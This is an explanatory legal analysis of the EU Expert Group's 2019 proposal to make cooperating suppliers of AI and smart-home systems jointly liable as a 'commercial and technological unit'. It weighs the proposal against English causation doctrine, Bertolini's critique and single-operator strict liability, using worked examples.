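# The EU Expert Group's proposal for joint liability of "commercial and technological units"

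## What the Expert Group proposed in 2019

Many digital products combine parts from several companies. A smart home may contain an alarm from one manufacturer and a central hub from another, both running on software that a third company maintains. If the system fails and causes a loss, the victim may be able to prove that something in it went wrong, but not whose part it was. In some European countries the claim can then fail, even when one of the suppliers certainly caused the harm.

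*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed joint liability for suppliers who work together closely enough to form a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that some part of the unit caused the harm but not which part, each supplier would owe the victim compensation for the whole loss. The suppliers would have to settle among themselves who ultimately bears the cost.

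### The group and its mandate

The Commission set up the group in March 2018, about a year after the European Parliament asked it for legislation on civil liability for robots and AI. The group had two formations, one for the Product Liability Directive (the EU's 1985 law on defective products) and one for new technologies. The New Technologies Formation, here called the Expert Group, wrote the report, which came out on 21 November 2019 according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Expert Group had sixteen listed members and met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019, working through cases such as autonomous cars, drones and smart homes.

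The members wrote as independent experts and state at the front of the report that it reflects only their views, and that the Commission is not responsible for how others use it. Their 34 "Key Findings" are therefore recommendations, which bind neither the Commission nor any court. The group's mandate covered only liability outside contract. A homeowner who bought a faulty alarm may well have a contractual claim against the shop, and the proposal on units does not affect that claim.

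### Some terms

Tort law covers harm outside contract, and a person liable for such harm is called a tortfeasor. Most tort law in the EU is national, with product liability the main exception. Liability is broadly either fault-based or strict. Fault-based liability requires a breach of a duty of care, so the homeowner would have to prove, for example, that the alarm maker tested its firmware carelessly. Strict liability requires no breach, so under the 1985 directive a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

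When several parties are jointly and severally liable for the same damage, the victim may claim the full sum from any one of them, or parts of it from several, as long as the total does not exceed the loss. A party that has paid more than its share can then seek redress by claiming the excess from the others. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and if one of them has no money, the victim goes without that share.

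All of this assumes that the court knows who the tortfeasors are. In a case of alternative causation, one of several known candidates caused the harm, but nobody can prove which. European legal systems handle such cases in different ways, and the Expert Group proposed a special rule for one type.

### Key Finding 29, condition by condition

The rule itself is a single sentence, Key Finding 29, and each part of it does some work.

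First, two or more persons must cooperate "on a contractual or similar basis". It is not enough that their devices work side by side in the same house. The experts do not define "similar", but they do not seem to require a contract between every pair of suppliers. In one of their examples, a hardware producer has separate contracts with a software company and a cloud company, and the experts treat all three as collaborating.

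The cooperation must also concern different elements of the same unit. An element can be a physical device, a piece of software or a continuing service. In its explanation of the rule, the Expert Group describes the unit as a digital ecosystem whose parts come from different parties.

The victim has to prove that at least one element caused the damage "in a way triggering liability". The element's supplier must therefore have been liable for the failure under some existing rule, for instance because the element was defective or the supplier was careless. Showing only that the system failed is not enough. Suppose that only two explanations for a failure remain, a defect in one company's device and an outage at another company for which the law holds nobody responsible. Read literally, Key Finding 29 does not help this victim, because one of the two explanations involves no liability and the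 victim therefore cannot show that an element caused the harm in the required way.

Finally, the victim must be unable to show which element caused the damage. If the victim can show from the log files that the alarm never sent a signal because of a bug in its own firmware, the alarm maker is liable under ordinary principles, and the victim does not need to rely on the concept of a unit.

In a hypothetical case, a failure has a single cause, and any of three cooperating suppliers would be liable if the cause lay in its part. A court puts the probability at 30% for each supplier and 10% for an outside cause. Common-law courts require a fact to be more likely than not, so the victim would lose against each supplier individually unless national law has a special rule for alternative causation. Under Key Finding 29, the court would add up the probabilities for the unit, which gives 90%, and the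 victim would win against all three. Key Finding 29 does not set a standard of proof, however, and most civil-law systems traditionally require near certainty or at least a high degree of probability, so 90% might not be enough there.

The rule relieves the victim of having to connect the harm to a particular supplier but leaves every other requirement in place, so it creates no new ground of liability. The experts' overview of possible reforms likewise lists it among the adjustments for difficulties in proving causation and other elements of a claim, separately from their proposals on strict liability and duties of care. However, a supplier whose part worked perfectly might have to pay under this rule when it would have paid nothing before. For that supplier, the distinction between a new ground of liability and a relaxed rule of proof would make little practical difference.

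### What counts as a unit

Key Finding 30 contains three factors for deciding whether a set of products and services forms a commercial and technological unit:

- any joint or coordinated marketing of the elements;
- how far the elements depend on each other technically and operate together;
- how specific or exclusive the combination is.

A court would weigh these three factors, and the experts set no threshold for any of them. The Key Finding lists the factors without ranking them, but the experts write in their explanation that marketing is the primary consideration and that the other two also count. They concede that borderline cases may be difficult.

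The Expert Group's main example, Illustration 20, concerns a smart home. Manufacturer A produces an alarm system, which someone adds to a smart-home environment from producer B. Installer C sets it up, and the hub runs on an ecosystem from provider D. A burglar breaks in, the alarm system fails to alert the police properly, and the homeowner suffers a significant loss.

A, B and D have detailed contracts with each other about how their components interoperate and about related marketing, so these three form the unit. The experts mention no such contracts with C, and the rule applies only once C's installation work and external causes have been ruled out. If the evidence then can't show which of A, B and D was responsible, the homeowner can sue all three and recover the whole loss from whichever is easiest to collect from. If C's work may still have been the cause, the possible causes are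 not all within the unit, and the homeowner has to rely on whatever national law provides for alternative causation.

The example is incomplete because the experts do not identify the legal basis on which A, B or D would be liable. Elsewhere in the report they write that smart-home appliances are typically not suitable for strict operator liability, where the operator is the person who controls the risk of a technology's operation and benefits from it. That leaves product liability and fault, but a malfunction does not by itself establish a defect, let alone a breach of duty. The experts go directly from the alarm's malfunction to the suppliers' liability without addressing the condition about triggering liability.

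Illustration 21 adds a network provider, E, whose internet connection dropped out for a time and may have been the real reason no alert reached the police. E is normally outside the unit. The alarm depends on an internet connection, which would be a strong reason to include E if technical dependence were the only test. But that dependence is not specific to E, because smart-home equipment does not need a connection from any particular company. The consumer also has no reason to expect special cooperation between E and the other three. The answer might change if the companies sold the connection as part of a package and E advertised its network as an especially reliable basis for this type of smart home. The experts describe that as a rather exceptional case.

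A wider unit makes the victim's task easier by adding a defendant and reducing the number of alternative explanations that the evidence must exclude. If E is outside the unit, the outage is an external cause, and the homeowner's case under Key Finding 29 fails unless the evidence excludes it. If E is part of the unit, a culpable outage is one more way the unit may have caused the harm, so nobody has to exclude it.

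### What the wording leaves open

A member of the unit can avoid liability by proving that the unit did not cause the malfunction, as any of A, B and D may do in Illustration 20. The experts do not say whether A can also avoid liability by proving that its own alarm was in perfect order.

There is something to be said for either answer. Key Finding 29 imposes liability on "all potential tortfeasors", and a company that has proved its element sound is hardly a potential tortfeasor any more. On the other hand, the only defence in the illustration concerns the unit as a whole, and if the experts had wanted an individual defence this was the obvious place to mention it. The choice would matter most where the trouble lay in the connection between the parts. Suppose that A's alarm and B's hub each work exactly as specified but misread each other's signals. If each company can escape by showing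 that its own part met its specification, both may do so, and the homeowner is left with nothing. (It is not obvious that such a failure meets the condition that "at least one element" caused the damage in the first place, although the experts do mention risks of interaction and interoperability when they defend the rule.)

The second gap is that the experts do not make clear who must rule out outside causes. Key Finding 25 keeps the general rule that victims prove what caused their harm, and under Key Finding 29 the victim must demonstrate that an element of the unit was responsible, which suggests that the burden falls on the homeowner. Yet in Illustration 20 the experts write only "if it can be shown" that neither C nor an external cause was to blame, without specifying by whom. A, B and D are then all liable unless they prove that the unit was not the cause. If the homeowner has already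 proved that it was, this adds little, since defendants may always bring evidence against a claimant's case. If it is meant to shift the burden of proof, the homeowner needs to prove much less than Key Finding 29 suggests. Where the evidence is evenly balanced between a fault in the unit and a power cut, the homeowner gets nothing on the first reading and full compensation on the second.

A possible compromise appears a few pages earlier in the report, though the experts do not apply it to units. In Illustration 19, a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The cause may have been an original defect, the retailer's failure to install an update, an employee overloading the robot, a hacker interfering with it, teenagers jumping on it, or a tile falling from a roof. The Expert Group would add up the likelihood of all the causes attributable to the retailer. If the total significantly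 exceeded the combined likelihood of the others, the retailer would have to prove that none of its own causes was responsible. One could apply the same rule to a unit as if it were a single retailer, but a legislator would have to decide to do so.

### Redress

Key Finding 31 covers redress between tortfeasors after one of them has paid the victim. Liability for redress is generally several, so each of the others owes the one who paid only its own identified share. But if some of the others form a unit, they are jointly and severally liable for their combined share to a tortfeasor outside it. This applies whether or not the victim relied on the concept of a unit in the original claim.

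In Illustration 23, the unit consists of a hardware producer, a software provider and a provider of several cloud services. Another tortfeasor has compensated the victim and may recover the three companies' entire combined share from any one of them. Unlike in the burglary example, all three companies caused the damage, so the concept of a unit serves a different purpose at this stage. The tortfeasor who paid the victim does not have to work out each company's share, and the risk that one company cannot pay shifts to the other two.

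For example, suppose an outsider to a unit pays a victim's entire loss of €100,000. The outsider's own share of the responsibility is €40,000, and the unit's three members owe the other €60,000, in shares of €20,000, €25,000 and €15,000. The member that owes €15,000 is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under ordinary several redress, the outsider collects €20,000 and €25,000. It bears the remaining €55,000, which is its own share plus the €15,000 that the insolvent company should have paid. Under the unit rule, it can demand the full €60,000 from either solvent member, assuming that member has the money, and it bears only its own €40,000. The missing €15,000 then falls on the companies that chose to do business with the insolvent one.

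The experts also do not settle how those companies divide it. If the member whose share was €25,000 pays the whole €60,000, it can presumably recover only €20,000 from its solvent partner, since several redress is the general rule and the exception protects only outsiders. It would then bear €15,000 more than its own share, unless the companies' contracts provide otherwise.

The wording is also slightly inconsistent, since Key Finding 29 concerns a commercial "and" technological unit, while Key Finding 31 has "and/or". Read literally, this means a purely commercial group could count as a unit for redress but not for the victim's claim, and in Illustration 23 the experts do call the three companies simply a "commercial unit". But Key Finding 31 also refers back to Key Findings 29 and 30 for the meaning of the term, so loose drafting is at least as likely. Later usage by members of the group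 does not help much. Maria Lillà Montagnani, one of the members, and Mirta Cavallo wrote of "commercial or technological" units in *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2021), and read the concept broadly enough to include every producer or operator of a smart home's devices. Four other members helped write the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), a model law from the European Law Institute, a non-profit legal research body, and its summary has "technological and commercial units".

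## The case for making the suppliers answer together

### The gap in proof

A claimant in tort normally has to satisfy the "but for" test. In English law, as the UK Supreme Court set out in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct.

The test works badly when an injury has two possible causes. In Illustration 22 of the Expert Group's report, a patient suffers a cut artery during an operation with an AI-driven surgical robot. Either the surgeon made a mistake, or the robot executed the surgeon's movements wrongly. If either error is disregarded, the other may still have caused the injury. If each explanation is 50% likely, the patient cannot show that either is more likely than not, and so loses against both, even though one of the two certainly caused the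 injury.

The experts do not say whether the surgeon and the robot's maker form a unit, but the patient may not need the rule on units. Another of their proposals would make a hospital answer for a surgical robot as it does for human staff, so the patient could probably sue the hospital whichever explanation is right. The homeowner in the burglary example has no one comparable to sue in tort, so the smart home is a better test of the rule.

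### Three existing answers

The Expert Group finds three answers to alternative causation in European law. Under the first, nobody is liable, because the evidence against each candidate is insufficient. Under the second, which the experts call the majority view, all the candidates are jointly and severally liable. The third and most modern is proportional liability, where each candidate's share equals the probability that it caused the harm. Article 3:103 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code written by academics, adopts proportional liability, typically with equal shares if nobody can determine the probabilities.

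To compare them, take an invented case with a loss of €90,000 and three suppliers who are equally likely to have caused it.

| Rule | Victim receives if all three can pay | Victim receives if one is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | €0 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Proportional liability | €90,000 | €60,000 |

Joint and proportional liability give the victim the same amount unless one of the suppliers cannot pay. Both make innocent companies pay, since only one of the three caused the loss. Joint liability is harder on them because victims will tend to sue the richest supplier. The experts concede that who caused the harm is then decided at the redress stage, "if ever".

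English law has tried all three answers for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure. Medical science cannot identify which employer's dust was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the Court of Appeal rejected three claims because such claimants were "quite unable to prove who was the culprit" (quoted in CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*). The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision in 2002 and allowed a victim to sue any employer whose breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Later that year, Parliament made the employers jointly and severally liable in mesothelioma cases.

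One of the claims in *Barker* concerned a Mr Patterson, whom four employers had wrongfully exposed to asbestos. Two of them, which were insolvent along with their insurers, accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure. His estate could expect to recover about 17% of the loss under proportional liability and all of it under joint liability.

### What the unit rule would add

A special rule for units may look redundant if most European countries already follow the majority view. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* reports that when the House of Lords looked at foreign law in *Fairchild*, it found decisions against the victim only in South Africa, Italy and Switzerland. In a country with joint liability for alternative causation, the homeowner would seem to get the €90,000 without the special rule.

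However, in the classic cases every defendant had done something wrong. In the American case *Summers*, two hunters fired at the same time, and nobody could tell whose shot hit the victim. The court held both liable because each had been negligent and letting both go would have been unjust. The employers in *Fairchild* had likewise all breached their duties. With a smart home, perhaps only one of the three companies sold a defective component, and the other two did everything right. A homeowner who cannot prove wrongdoing by any particular company therefore gets no help from a national rule that requires wrongdoing by all of them.

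Key Finding 29 requires only that one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability. In countries with the majority view, this may be its main contribution, but it is also the part that most needs justifying, since a careless hunter is at least to blame for something, while a supplier in the unit may have done nothing wrong. In countries where nobody is liable, or where liability is proportional, the change would be larger and simpler. The victim in the invented case would receive €90,000 instead of nothing or €60,000.

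### Parity with a product that had one maker

The experts' main justification is fairness between victims. In the past, one identifiable producer made the whole alarm system. If the system failed, the homeowner could sue that producer, in addition to any claim against the supplier of a component. A homeowner whose alarm now depends on three companies suffers the same loss from the same kind of failure. The suppliers chose to divide the work among themselves, when one company could just as well have provided the whole system. It is hard to see why the homeowner should recover less because of a business structure they didn't choose.

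Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) endorse a similar principle in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*. Their report, which Vodafone and Google supported through the think tank that published it, analyses liability rules by their effect on incentives. They recommend that users of an AI-powered product have the same protection as users of the same type of product without AI, but add that a society with different ethical views may want to depart from this.

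The comparison is strongest for systems that companies sell as a package, because a homeowner who bought an alarm, a siren and a telephone line from three unrelated companies in 1990 also had three possible defendants. The Expert Group's rule follows this argument fairly closely, since it would not cover unrelated companies either.

A rule on units would not be enough to give victims of multi-supplier systems the same protection as victims of a single maker's product. If the law on defective products does not cover software or cloud services, the victim of a failed smart home may have to prove carelessness, while the victim of a defective alarm from one maker does not. The experts dealt with this separately by proposing strict liability for producers of both physical and digital components. According to *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022), members of the group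 repeated that view in the European Law Institute's response to a Commission consultation.

The victim of a product with a single maker may also have a harder time than the experts suppose. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to a British consultation, gives the example of a fridge that catches fire. The manufacturer blames the AI system inside it, and the claimant has to pursue the maker of the chip, who is probably abroad. This seems too pessimistic, because the producer of a finished product is generally liable for its defects whichever component caused them. Still, a wealthy manufacturer can make it expensive to win on that point, and the homeowner with three defendants would face the same tactics from each of them.

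### Splitting a system to avoid liability

The experts also fear that providers might artificially split their systems into independent components, which would obscure the cause of a failure and dilute responsibility for it. Suppose a company makes a whole smart home and pays €90,000 when it fails. The company then moves the hub and the software into two subsidiaries, one of which has no assets. The next failure can't be traced to a particular part, and each of the three companies is equally likely to be responsible. In a country where alternative causation defeats the claim, the group pays nothing. In a country with proportional liability, it pays €60,000, because the subsidiary without assets can't pay its share. The group pays less in both cases, though its customers are no safer. Under the unit rule it would still pay €90,000, so it would gain nothing from the split.

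This fits Buiten and colleagues' general point that a party takes care according to its own costs and benefits. If a company can reduce its liability by hiring lawyers instead of testing its products, it will sometimes do that. But the argument holds only where the expected saving exceeds the cost of splitting the business, and where a court will recognise the pieces as a unit afterwards. The experts give no example of a company that has split up to reduce its liability, and companies have many ordinary reasons to specialise. Suppliers could also respond to the rule by advertising their parts separately, because joint marketing is the primary criterion. A court would then have to rely on technical dependence and exclusivity to treat the parts as a unit.

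### Control and contracts

The remaining argument is about efficiency. The suppliers are in the best position to control how their parts interact, and they can agree beforehand who will bear the cost of accidents, while a homeowner can do neither.

Economists would broadly accept the premise. Buiten and colleagues write that avoiding a failure may require care by each party, and that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Li and colleagues likewise argue that liability rules should give the parties along the AI value chain incentives to reduce the social costs of accidents. When an alarm and a hub misread each other's signals, the cheapest remedy is probably a joint test before launch, which only the suppliers can run.

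Joint liability will not necessarily make the suppliers run a worthwhile test. Suppose a test would cost the alarm maker €2,000 and reduce the three suppliers' expected accident losses by €3,000. The test is worth doing. But if the suppliers share every loss equally because nobody can tell who was responsible, the alarm maker saves only €1,000, while the other two save €2,000 between them without contributing. The alarm maker therefore has no reason to pay for the test.

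A contract can solve this. If the other two contribute, say, €1,500 towards the test, all three are better off. The rule on units is well designed for this because it applies only to suppliers who already cooperate on a contractual or similar basis and so have a chance to bargain. A rule that covered every device in the house would impose joint liability on companies that had never dealt with each other.

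Proportional liability with equal shares, however, would produce the same numbers. The alarm maker would again save €1,000 and again need a contribution from the others. So this part of the argument supports making the suppliers liable, but not making them *jointly* liable. Joint liability matters when one supplier may be unable to pay, because the solvent suppliers have to cover its share. That gives them a reason to check its finances or insist that it buy insurance, which they can do far more cheaply than the homeowner can.

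Joint liability may also bring out better evidence. If the victim's claim fails when the cause cannot be traced, all three suppliers benefit from leaving the cause unclear. Under joint liability, a supplier has a reason to produce logs that implicate a partner, at least when it seeks redress from that partner. The incentive would be stronger if the supplier could also defend itself against the victim by proving that its own part was sound, but the Expert Group left unclear whether it could.

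All of this assumes that the suppliers can bargain on reasonable terms. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a "squeezed middle" of companies that build applications on other companies' AI models. Such a company may be liable for negligence but unable to pass the cost up to the model's developer by contract. In a unit with one powerful supplier, the weaker ones might have to promise to reimburse it regardless of who was at fault. The victim would still get the €90,000, but the supplier best able to prevent the accident might no longer have much reason to do so.

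### The English alternative

English lawyers have considered whether courts could fill the gap without legislation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing law applies to harm from AI, but it does not bind any court.

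When opacity makes it impossible to prove what would otherwise have happened, the drafters suggest that a court might turn to *Fairchild*. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, distinguishes *Fairchild* from a second doctrine in the statement, "material contribution to damage", which covers several wrongdoers who together cause a single harm. That doctrine could help if a careless alarm maker and a careless hub maker both contributed to the same failure. It is less useful when only one of them did, which is the case Key Finding 29 addresses.

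*Fairchild* would be an awkward fit for a smart home. The homeowner would have to show that each defendant had breached a duty and so increased the risk, whereas under the unit rule only one element has to trigger liability. The possible causes would also have to be sufficiently alike. In *Barker*, the House of Lords contrasted the asbestos cases with *Wilsher*, where the Lords had reversed a ruling in favour of a premature baby, partly because excess oxygen was only one of five different conditions that might have damaged his eyes. A firmware bug, a faulty hub and a failed update look more like the different conditions in *Wilsher* than like repeated exposure to asbestos dust, although a court could perhaps describe all three as the same risk of a missed alert. As A&O Shearman note, the courts have also not yet applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so they would have to extend it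 to cover losses from a burglary.

Even a homeowner who overcame these obstacles might not recover in full. The UK Supreme Court describes Parliament's rule of joint and several liability as a rule for mesothelioma. A court that extended *Fairchild* to AI could therefore follow *Barker* and hold each supplier liable only for its share of the risk. In the invented case, the homeowner would then recover €60,000 if one of the three suppliers were insolvent.

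Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap in proving causation is more theoretical than real, and cited the mesothelioma claims as evidence that courts can close it. They did so only after the Court of Appeal had rejected the first victims' claims, and victims then needed an Act of Parliament to recover full compensation from solvent employers. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers doubts that judges will necessarily treat AI the same way, and warns that the uncertainty will make it hard for victims to find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

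## Objections, replies and the single-defendant alternative

### Uncertainty about the cause

The case for the unit rule assumes that the victim can prove that the unit caused the harm, but not which part of it did. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, Bertolini (2025) argues that victims of AI systems will usually be unable to prove much else besides, and that joint liability does not make up for this.

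Bertolini accepts that there is alternative causation in the textbook case where two hunters fire guns of the same calibre in the same direction and one bullet hits a third hunter. Both did the same dangerous thing, either shot would have been enough, and the only unknown is whose bullet it was. But he thinks accidents with advanced technology are more often like a death in the forest where nobody knows whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch killed the victim. He calls this causal uncertainty. Because it is unclear even which of the dangerous events took place, there is no ready list of wrongdoers to hold jointly liable.

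Bertolini's more realistic example is a man who has lost both arms and drives an adapted car with a bionic prosthesis, which uses AI to interpret his nerve signals. The car leaves the road and the crash kills him. He may have made an ordinary driving mistake, or reacted too late to a prosthesis failure he should have been able to correct. The prosthesis may have misread a signal, or the car may have been faulty. The maintenance company may have done its work badly, or he may have missed the appointment. Some of these explanations can be true together, while others exclude each other. If his own mistake was the only cause, the prosthesis maker and the maintenance company owe nothing, and joint liability would make the wrong people pay. Bertolini concludes that joint liability presupposes defendants who are at least partly liable, so someone has to resolve part of the uncertainty first.

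Bertolini mainly criticises here the European Parliament's 2020 plan to make all the operators of an AI system jointly liable. The plan defined operators so broadly that, for an automated car, he thinks they could include the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company behind a smart road. In a footnote, he says the Expert Group mislabels the cut artery in Illustration 22 as alternative causation. He considers it plain causal uncertainty, because perhaps only one of the two errors, the surgeon's or the robot's, happened.

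The critic is right that this case differs from that of the hunters, who both fired. But the Expert Group stipulates that one of the two errors caused the injury, which rules out other causes such as a wolf or a branch. Who should pay also doesn't depend on the label. The difference matters mainly for fairness, since a supplier in a unit may have done nothing comparable to firing a gun.

Most of the objection does not apply to the unit rule, because Key Finding 29 requires the victim to show first that an element of the unit caused the harm, which is the partial resolution Bertolini asks for. The driver's family would have to rule out his own mistake, the missed appointment and a fault in the car before the rule made either company liable. That would leave the prosthesis maker and the maintenance company as the possible causes, and they may well cooperate under a contract. Bertolini would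 still object that a maintenance company that did its job properly should not have to pay. The only answer is the one the experts give, that the companies chose to supply the system together and can settle the cost between them.

The objection is stronger as a doubt about how useful the rule is. Bertolini expects many more disputes about pure uncertainty than about alternative causation, though he supports this with examples rather than a count of cases. In the burglary, the outside explanations include a mistake by the installer, a power cut, an internet outage and a homeowner who forgot to switch the alarm on. If a court gives each of these a probability of 15%, that leaves 40% for the unit, and the homeowner loses even under the common-law standard. If log files then rule out every outside explanation except the installer's mistake, the unit's probability rises to about 73%, which is enough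 in a common-law court but probably not in many civil-law ones.

A lot therefore depends on the logs. The Expert Group wanted producers to build in logging where appropriate and proportionate, and wanted courts to presume the missing facts in the victim's favour if the logs do not exist or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that this would help much, because a producer can avoid the presumption by handing over the data. The victim then needs an expert to find and interpret the relevant entries, which is not worth paying for in a small claim. This is a good point about complex failures, but the unit rule requires less than a full explanation. Seeing from a log that the hub was online and the alarm was on takes little expertise, much less than working out why two programs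 misinterpreted each other's messages.

### Insurance and the choice of defendant

Joint liability may also raise insurance costs. Bertolini expects that if every operator might have to pay for every accident, each would insure against all the harm the system could cause, including harm from risks that operator does not control. The extra cost would discourage companies from offering useful technology.

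Suppose the three smart-home suppliers' customers suffer ten losses of €90,000 a year, or €900,000 in total. Joint liability leaves this total unchanged, because no victim can recover more than the loss, but it multiplies the overheads. If each policy costs €50,000 to administer, a single policy covering everything would cost €950,000 and three policies would cost €1,050,000, plus whatever the insurers spend on arguing about redress. The gap widens if each insurer fears that victims will choose to sue its client. If all three charge for half of the losses instead of a third, the total comes to €1.5 million, including administration.

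Suppliers in a unit could avoid most of this by buying one policy together, which they could arrange through their existing contracts. The mechanic and the network provider in Bertolini's automated car example probably have no such contracts. The objection is therefore stronger against the Parliament's plan than against the unit rule, as long as the suppliers know they are in a unit.

Bertolini and Episcopo see benefits in the Expert Group's version of joint liability. It would give companies that supply a product together a reason to agree on who bears which risk, which encourages good risk management, and it would simplify the victim's claim. But they warn that victims may still sue the weaker defendant, such as the owner of an automated vehicle instead of its producer, and that this defendant may have neither the money nor the incentive to seek redress afterwards.

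The owner of a car does not normally supply any part of it, so the unit rule would not normally apply to the owner. But a unit can contain both a start-up and a multinational. Many victims will sue whichever has more money, but some may prefer to sue a company in their own country that can't afford a long trial. If the start-up pays the €90,000, it can recover from each partner only that partner's identified share. Nobody could identify the faulty part when the victim sued, and identifying it may be no easier a year later. Unless the contracts fix the shares, the start-up may bear the whole loss.

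A default rule for redress within a unit could help here. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from the American "Superfund" system for cleaning up polluted sites, which it describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. A legislator could adapt this idea by presuming that the members of a unit owe equal shares. The start-up would then recover €60,000 from its two partners unless one of them proved that it owed less.

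A powerful supplier could still use a contract to make the start-up bear all the liability. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that the developer of a continuously deployed AI system and the company that deploys it should have a joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, and that the developer should not be able to pass this duty down the supply chain by contract. A similar ban on passing on liability for compensation would protect the start-up. It would also limit the bargaining on which the efficiency argument for the unit rule depends, because the smaller company is sometimes the one that can prevent the accident most cheaply.

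### An assistant built on another company's model

Companies can bargain or insure in advance only if they can tell whether they form a unit, and with AI products this may be hard. In the usual supply chain described in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a developer trains a model, and one or more deployers then adapt it for particular uses, typically on cloud infrastructure.

In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells an assistant that controls home heating. The assistant runs on a large developer's general-purpose model and on a third company's cloud servers. In January, while the owner is away, the heating goes off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does €90,000 of damage. Either the firm's software sent the wrong instruction, the model misread a correct one, or the cloud service lost a command.

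Technical interdependence suggests that all three companies form a unit, since the assistant does not work without the model and the servers. The other two factors suggest the opposite, since the developer and the cloud company sell to anyone and do not advertise the assistant. The cloud company looks much like the internet provider in Illustration 21. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Expert Group member Devillier, also leaves that provider out of the unit unless it is part of a joint offer.

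The model is harder to classify. The firm may have spent months fitting its software to this particular model, so it would see the combination as quite specific, but to the developer the firm is one customer among thousands. The experts do not say whose perspective counts. Because they treat marketing as the primary consideration, a court would probably leave the developer out as well. That would leave only the firm, and a single company is not a unit. The rule would then not help the homeowner, even though the firm built its product in an ordinary way.

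A unit would be easier to find in a collaboration like the multi-year one on AI models that Apple and Google described in a joint statement in January 2026 (discussed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*). Many arrangements fall in between. The developer might let the firm put a "powered by" badge on its website, list the assistant in its app store, or lend the firm an engineer for a month. Each of these makes a unit more likely, but it is hard to say which would be enough.

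Bertolini and Episcopo make a similar complaint about the Expert Group's distinction between high-risk and low-risk technologies: a company might learn which rules applied to it only when a judge decided, after the accident. A model developer with 10,000 business customers would face that uncertainty with each of them. One reply is that courts routinely apply vague standards, such as reasonable care, and gradually clarify them through their decisions. A legislator could also presume that a unit exists wherever companies sell a package under one brand, but that would settle only the easy cases.

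American law draws the line differently. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) summarises the doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the larger product only if the component is itself defective, if the integration makes it defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in the integration. Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, builds on this body of law in the *Journal of Tort Law*. The article proposes that courts consider, among other things:

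- the relative expertise of the companies involved;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the context of the system's deployment;
- whether the component's supplier should foresee the particular use and its risks;
- how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

Joint marketing, which matters most for a unit, is not on this list. In the burst pipe case, the developer's expertise and its ability to correct a fault in the model for all its customers at once both count in favour of holding it liable. But it had no part in building the assistant and may not have foreseen that its model would control a boiler. The result is no easier to predict than under the Expert Group's three factors.

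The Expert Group's factors identify a group that shares liability when nobody knows whose part failed. The component test instead requires a finding about each supplier, and a homeowner who can't tell whether the model or the firm's software failed can't show that the model was defective.

Botero Arcila also wrote a 2025 study for Mozilla, which describes how hard it is to identify the cause of an AI accident, or the several mistakes that often lie behind it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). As a baseline, the study recommends that companies along the chain share responsibility if someone can demonstrate fault, with an eased or reversed burden of proof and better access to evidence. In some cases, it recommends that courts and regulators go further and apply product liability or another strict liability regime.

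Under the baseline, the owner of the flooded house might get access to all three companies' records and benefit from a presumption against each of them. A company that proved it had been careful would pay nothing, which is fairer to an innocent supplier than the unit rule. Courts also wouldn't have to decide who belongs to a unit. But if all three companies proved they had been careful, the owner would bear the €90,000 loss.

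### One defendant, with redress along the chain

Bertolini would avoid these problems by settling in advance whom the victim should sue. For high-risk AI systems, he proposes strict liability for a single operator, the party that controls the system and benefits economically from it. Of the parties using the AI to provide a product or service, this would generally be the last one in contact with the victim. The operator's only defences would be force majeure (an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control) and possibly total recklessness by the victim. It could not avoid liability by proving that another company's component had failed. Bertolini compares this to EU sales law, where the seller is liable to the consumer for faulty goods regardless of who caused the fault.

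If the rule covered the heating assistant, the small firm would pay the €90,000. It could then seek redress from the developer or the cloud company under product liability or contract law, or negotiate with them. Bertolini's best argument for this is that a firm that has compensated many victims has more reason to investigate a fault than any one victim does. Suppose the same fault in the model causes a hundred losses of €5,000, and an investigation costs €40,000. No homeowner would pay for the investigation, but a firm that has compensated all hundred has €500,000 at stake and probably would. The firm can also insure itself and spread the premium over its prices.

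Having a single defendant removes uncertainty about which company in the chain was responsible, which the unit rule also addresses, but it leaves some causal uncertainty. In the case of the driver with the bionic arm, someone must still decide whether the prosthesis contributed to the crash. If his family has to prove that it did, they face the same problem of proof as with the bullet, the wolf and the branch. If they don't, the prosthesis provider in effect insures its customers against their own driving mistakes.

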